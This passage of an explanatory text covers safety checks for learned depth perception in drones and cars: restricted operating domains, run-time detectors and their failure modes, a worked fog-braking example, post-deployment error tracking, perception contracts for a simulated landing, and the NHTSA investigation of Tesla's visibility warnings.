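The ODD excludes cables because their geometry makes them hard to match. A cable 2 cm thick is only 0.64 pixels wide in the image at 25 m. If it runs parallel to the line between the cameras, it looks the same along its length, so many disparities match equally well. A larger random sample would measure this weakness more precisely, but keeping the routes away from cables removes the hazard.

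The alignment claim is just as important, because turning one camera sideways by 0.2 degrees changes the disparity by about 2.8 pixels. If the turn is in the wrong direction, this change uses up the whole 2.7-pixel allowance, even if the network matches every pixel perfectly.

To turn the miss rate into a collision rate, the developer also needs to know how often an obstacle blocks the route. If this happens once in 100 flight hours, a miss rate of one in 1,000 means one missed obstacle in 100,000 hours. The developer has to get the frequency of blocked routes from flight records, because the test pilots steered towards obstacles on purpose.

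Before extending the ODD to winter flights, the developer would need a new sample that includes bare branches and snow-covered ground.

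## Restricting use and detecting unfamiliar conditions in operation

The delivery drone's ODD excludes fog, but fog can form after take-off. Developers therefore usually combine a restricted ODD with a run-time detector that checks whether conditions still match the tested ones. If they don't, the detector triggers a fallback, such as braking, landing or handing control to a person.

A detector can greatly reduce the risk from untested conditions. Suppose these make up 1% of the scenes a vehicle encounters, and the depth network fails on all of them. Without a detector, they add one percentage point to the overall failure rate. A detector that misses 5% of them, combined with a fallback that always works, reduces this to 0.05 points.

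In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give several reasons for using such detectors. A network learned from examples has no exact specification, nobody can test it on every image in the ODD, and it can be wrong even when its confidence score is high. They distinguish internal detectors, which are part of the network, from external ones, which examine its input, internal features or output.

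### Five kinds of detector

Most detectors calculate a number, compare it with a threshold that the developer has fixed beforehand, and output an alarm or no alarm.

| Detector | Input | Alarm when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image quality and weather | The current image | Contrast or sharpness is too low, or too many pixels are pure white or black |
| Distance from the training data | The network's internal features for the image | The features are farther from the training average than those of almost all normal images |
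| The network's own uncertainty | Its scores for the candidate disparities, or the outputs of several copies | The spread is too large |
| Left-right consistency | One disparity map for each camera | Too many pixels disagree |
| Second sensor | Camera distance and radar or laser distance to the same object | The difference is larger than normal measurement errors explain |

**Image quality.** In the fog formula used earlier, an object at distance D keeps a share 20^(−D/V) of its contrast, where V is the visibility. If a road sign 50 m away has kept a quarter of its usual contrast, V is 50 × ln 20/ln 4, or about 108 m. A car whose ODD requires 200 m would raise an alarm. The distance to the sign should come from a map, because the depth network may already be failing. A detector that averages over the whole image can miss small patches of glare. With KITTI's camera, a patch just large enough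 to hide a car 50 m away covers about 0.12% of the image. Image-quality checks also miss dangers in clear images, such as mirrors.

**Distance from the training data.** A common version works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the features from one layer.
2. Calculate the mean μ of these features and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together.
3. For a new image with features z, calculate (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ). With a single feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean.
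4. Raise an alarm if the result is higher than for 99% of held-out normal images.

Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, tested a simpler version that compares the images' colours directly. They trained a network to steer a car in a driving game, then brightened or darkened the images by up to 120 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The steering was usable at +40, borderline at +80 and useless at +120. They also measured how far the colour histograms of two frames overlap, where 1 means identical. For two pairs of frames, the overlap was 0.80 and 0.83 at the original brightness, between 0.37 and 0.63 after a shift of 40 levels, and between 0.16 and 0.28 after a shift of 80. In these pairs, a threshold of 0.3 would separate the usable images from the borderline ones.

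Sikar and Garcez argue that the system should hand over control beyond such a limit. But their threshold comes from brightness changes alone, and a colour histogram ignores where the colours are, so turning the picture upside down leaves the histogram unchanged. Even a detector that uses learned features is likely to miss that a knock has turned the camera by a tenth of a degree, because the images still look normal.

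If a stereo network gives a probability to each candidate disparity, the spread of those probabilities measures its uncertainty. For the fence 10 m away in the earlier example, the correct disparity is 38.9 pixels and a match that is off by one bar gives 46.1. If the network gives each a probability of one half, the standard deviation is 3.6 pixels, which would trigger an alarm set at 2 pixels. But a mirror can produce a single sharp peak at the distance of the reflection, which triggers no alarm. Comparing several networks helps only if they make different mistakes, and the monocular networks tested on HAMMER often made the same ones.

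**Left-right consistency.** The detector marks a pixel as unreliable if its disparities in the left and right disparity maps differ by more than, say, 1 pixel, and raises an alarm when the share of such pixels is well above normal. This works well for detecting dirt or a raindrop on one lens, but like other geometric checks, it can miss calibration errors and the false depths that mirrors produce.

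A second sensor can check stereo depth during operation, but the check can miss large distance errors. Radar might measure a lorry at 50 m while the stereo network places it at 60 m. With KITTI's cameras, that is a disparity error of only 1.3 pixels. If the developer allows a difference of 2 pixels to avoid constant false alarms, the network can place the lorry as far away as 67 m without triggering an alarm. The check also fails if both sensors miss the object. When the sensors disagree, the vehicle needs a rule for choosing between them, and braking for the shorter distance may cause many needless stops. Ferreira and colleagues make a similar point about emergency braking with a laser scanner. A simple laser signal cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving car, and stopping fully for everything it detects would make the vehicle much less usable.

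### Testing the detector

Ferreira and colleagues warn that a network can be correct on unfamiliar images and wrong on familiar ones. It may measure the distance to an oddly painted van correctly but fail on an ordinary glass door. They therefore recommend judging a detector by how many wrong outputs it catches rather than how many unfamiliar images it flags.

To measure the detector's miss rate, a developer needs labelled scenes on which the network fails, including some from outside the ODD. If the detector catches the failures in each of 60 independent foggy scenes, its miss rate in that kind of fog is below 5% at 95% confidence. This result does not bound its miss rate in dust. The developer could test new conditions more fairly by tuning the detector on fog and glare, then testing it on dust. But the next condition may resemble none of the three, so the two-worlds argument applies to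 the detector as well.

A good reply to this objection is that a detector has an easier task than a depth network, because it gives only one yes-or-no answer about the scene, while the network estimates a distance at every pixel. A detector can also be simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, and Ferreira and colleagues consider simplicity a key property of safety monitors. For the drone, a visibility meter at the clinic does not depend on anything learned from images.

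The developer can also choose what happens when the detector fails. If the drone may take off only when the visibility meter reports at least 2 km, a meter that stops reporting keeps it on the ground. The developer doesn't have to list every kind of bad weather for this rule to work, but it covers only dangers that lower the meter's reading.

Failing safely also requires a safe fallback. A drone over farmland can usually land, but a car that stops on a foggy motorway may be hit from behind. An aircraft close to the runway can abandon its landing if the alarm comes early enough.

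### A fog bank at 100 km/h

Suppose, with invented figures, that once in 200 hours of driving a car encounters a fog bank that makes its depth network unreliable. Its detector checks ten images a second and wrongly flags one normal image in 1,000. An alarm for every flagged image would give 36 false alarms an hour, so the developer requires ten flagged images in a row before an alarm. This cuts false alarms to one in 20 hours but adds a second of delay, and the detector now misses 5% of fog banks.

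In 20,000 hours, the car meets 100 fog banks. The detector catches 95 of them but also raises 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in eleven is genuine, so drivers may learn to ignore the alarms.

The delay matters even more. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h in the fog, where visibility is 100 m, and a lorry has stopped 100 m ahead when the detector flags the first image. The car can brake at 6 m/s², and the driver needs 2.5 seconds to take over after the alarm.

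| Distance travelled | Driver takes over | Car brakes by itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| During detection (1 s) | 27.8 m | 27.8 m |
| While the driver reacts (2.5 s) | 69.4 m | 0 m |
| While braking | 64.3 m | 64.3 m |
| Total | 161.5 m | 92.1 m |

If the car brakes by itself, it stops about 8 m short of the lorry. If the driver has to take over, the car hits the lorry even though the detector works as designed. The driver could take over in time only below about 70 km/h.

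Suppose a stopped vehicle blocks the road in one of every 100 fog banks. If the car brakes automatically, a blocked fog bank is dangerous only when the detector misses the fog, which happens once in 400,000 hours. If the car hands control to the driver instead, every blocked fog bank is dangerous, and the car meets one every 20,000 hours. A detector test that counts late alarms as successes would not reveal this twentyfold difference.

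### Tracking failures after deployment

Run-time detectors look for conditions in which the network might fail. Developers can also track how often it actually does. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) distinguish harmful changes, which raise a model's error noticeably, from benign ones, which can safely be ignored. Their method has four steps:

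1. From a held-out test, calculate an upper limit on the model's error before deployment.
2. Decide how much increase is tolerable.
3. As labelled cases arrive from use, keep updating a lower limit on the model's current error.
4. Issue a warning when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerated increase.

An ordinary statistical test does not allow for this constant checking. If a developer ran an independent test every day, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days would be over 99%. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use limits that remain valid however often someone checks them, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen value, even if conditions keep changing.

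A simple test of this kind could track missed obstacles. Say the held-out test showed a miss rate below 0.1%, and the developer tolerates 0.2%. The monitoring test starts with a score of 1, which each miss multiplies by 5 and each detected obstacle multiplies by 0.992. Each factor is the probability of that result at a 1% miss rate divided by its probability at a 0.2% miss rate. The developer issues a warning when the score reaches 20. If the true miss rate is no higher than 0.2%, the chance of ever issuing a warning is at most one in 20.

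If the miss rate has risen to 1%, the warning comes after about 440 labelled encounters on average. The fleet of 100 cars from the earlier example has ten encounters an hour, so it would collect them in under two days. But if the labels take two weeks to arrive, the fleet has another 3,360 encounters in the meantime and misses about 34 obstacles.

A long run of good results also delays the warning. After 1,000 encounters without a miss, the score has fallen to about 0.0003, and detecting the same increase takes about 1,400 encounters. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way to avoid this delay, which is to start a new test at every step and issue a warning when any of the tests does. With this method, false alarms will eventually occur, so the developer has to choose an acceptable average time between them.

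The method also requires an error measure with an upper limit, such as a yes-or-no record of whether the system missed an obstacle. An error in metres qualifies only if it is capped.

The labels are the hardest part. A car can sometimes supply its own, because a stereo measurement that is uncertain when an object is 50 m away becomes accurate to a few centimetres at 5 m. This works only for objects that the car approaches and recognises. If the company labels only the encounters that led to a complaint or a crash, the measured rate is a poor estimate of the true one. Labelling a small random share of encounters avoids that bias but slows detection. In *Available Guardrails*, a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic usually missed a small harmful change.

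### How much error a controller can tolerate

The drone's limit of 2.7 pixels came from working backwards from its braking distance to the largest disparity error that would still let it stop. A perception contract does this more generally. It specifies, for each true position of a vehicle, which estimates of that position are acceptable. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

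- **Conformance:** under the listed conditions, the perception system's estimates stay within the acceptable set.
- **Correctness:** as long as the estimates stay within that set, the controller keeps the vehicle safe.

Correctness can be proved from the vehicle's equations of motion, without any images. Conformance has to be tested on images.

Li and colleagues applied the method to a simulated camera-based aircraft landing. A neural network finds known points on the runway, and a geometric calculation estimates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The aircraft starts its approach 2.3 km from the touchdown point and has to stay within successively smaller boxes. The researchers varied the brightness of the surroundings and the angle of the sun.

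The algorithm samples positions and lighting conditions, records the errors and fits a contract to them. It then calculates all the paths the aircraft could take if its estimates stayed within the contract. If some of those paths leave the safe boxes, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and tries again. After 12 rounds, it found a set of lighting conditions for which all the calculated paths stayed within the safe boxes.

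The goal was for at least 90% of estimates to conform to the contract, with a margin of one percentage point and 99.9% confidence. The formula ln(1/δ)/(2ε²), with δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, gives a required sample size of about 34,500. Of the 40,000 samples used, 92.4% conformed. However, the algorithm fits the contract to those same samples, and the formula is strictly valid only for a contract fixed in advance.

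New simulated landings provide a better check. All 30 landings in the approved lighting were safe, and 98.6% of the roughly 30,000 estimates conformed. Eight of the ten landings outside the approved lighting left the safe boxes. The method found a useful boundary, but 30 safe landings only show that the failure rate in the approved lighting is below about 10%.

The boundary would have been hard to guess. Performance was poor in dim light, as expected, but also in nearly normal light when the sun was 14 to 23 degrees from the runway, because glare hid the runway points. The system worked reliably with the sun at the same angle but dimmer surroundings. An operational design domain (ODD) that set separate limits for brightness and sun angle would either allow operation in glare or exclude safe conditions.

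The safety proof applies only while every estimate conforms. In the 30 landings, an average of nearly 14 estimates per landing did not conform. The landings were still safe in simulation, but the proof did not guarantee this.

Li and colleagues also state that the guarantee makes sense only if the sampling distribution stays the same in use. A wet runway or worn markings could change the errors without changing either of the two measured lighting conditions. Li and colleagues suggest using contracts to detect such problems in flight, but this is difficult because the contract depends on the aircraft's true position. The aircraft has only the camera's estimate, so the detector would have to work out every true position that could have produced that estimate.

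### The US investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

A current American investigation concerns a run-time detector in millions of cars. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras and requires constant driver supervision. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system" to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver.

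The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened the investigation on 17 October 2024. At the time, it covered about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, from CarComplaints.com, describes the four crashes known by then, including one in which a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian.

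On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto describes as a required step before NHTSA can pursue a recall. A new summary under the same title, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. NHTSA planned to analyse six more incidents.

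Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. The nine crashes are not an independent test of the update, because Tesla knew of at least the fatal one before it began development.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for much of the evidence needed to judge such a detector. For two versions of the detector, the agency requested the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, and how many examples in each show fog, glare or airborne dust. It also requested the detector's thresholds and its counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. The agency asked how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view and the alert, and whether changes to reduce false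 braking had led to more missed detections. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed one visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

The agency also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) connects this request to Tesla's decision to remove radar. The document's title alone does not show what Tesla's engineers found.

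Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on validation work, the crashes and false alarms. The question about the detector's datasets and error counts kept its August deadline. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still listed the March upgrade as the latest step in the visibility case. As of early December 2026, the case appears to have led to no public defect finding or recall, and NHTSA's March summary says only that the data "raise concerns".

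The nine crashes cannot give the detector's miss rate, because the list leaves out the times when the detector warned the driver early enough. They also cannot give a crash rate in fog or glare, which would require knowing the distance driven in those conditions. NHTSA suspects the list is incomplete, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented crashes from being identified consistently.

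The public documents also do not separate errors in estimated distance from failures to recognise a vehicle, late warnings or inattentive drivers. Tesla has not published its validation data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the detector failed in conditions its tests had covered or left out. More test data of the same kind might have revealed the problem in the first case, but not in the second.
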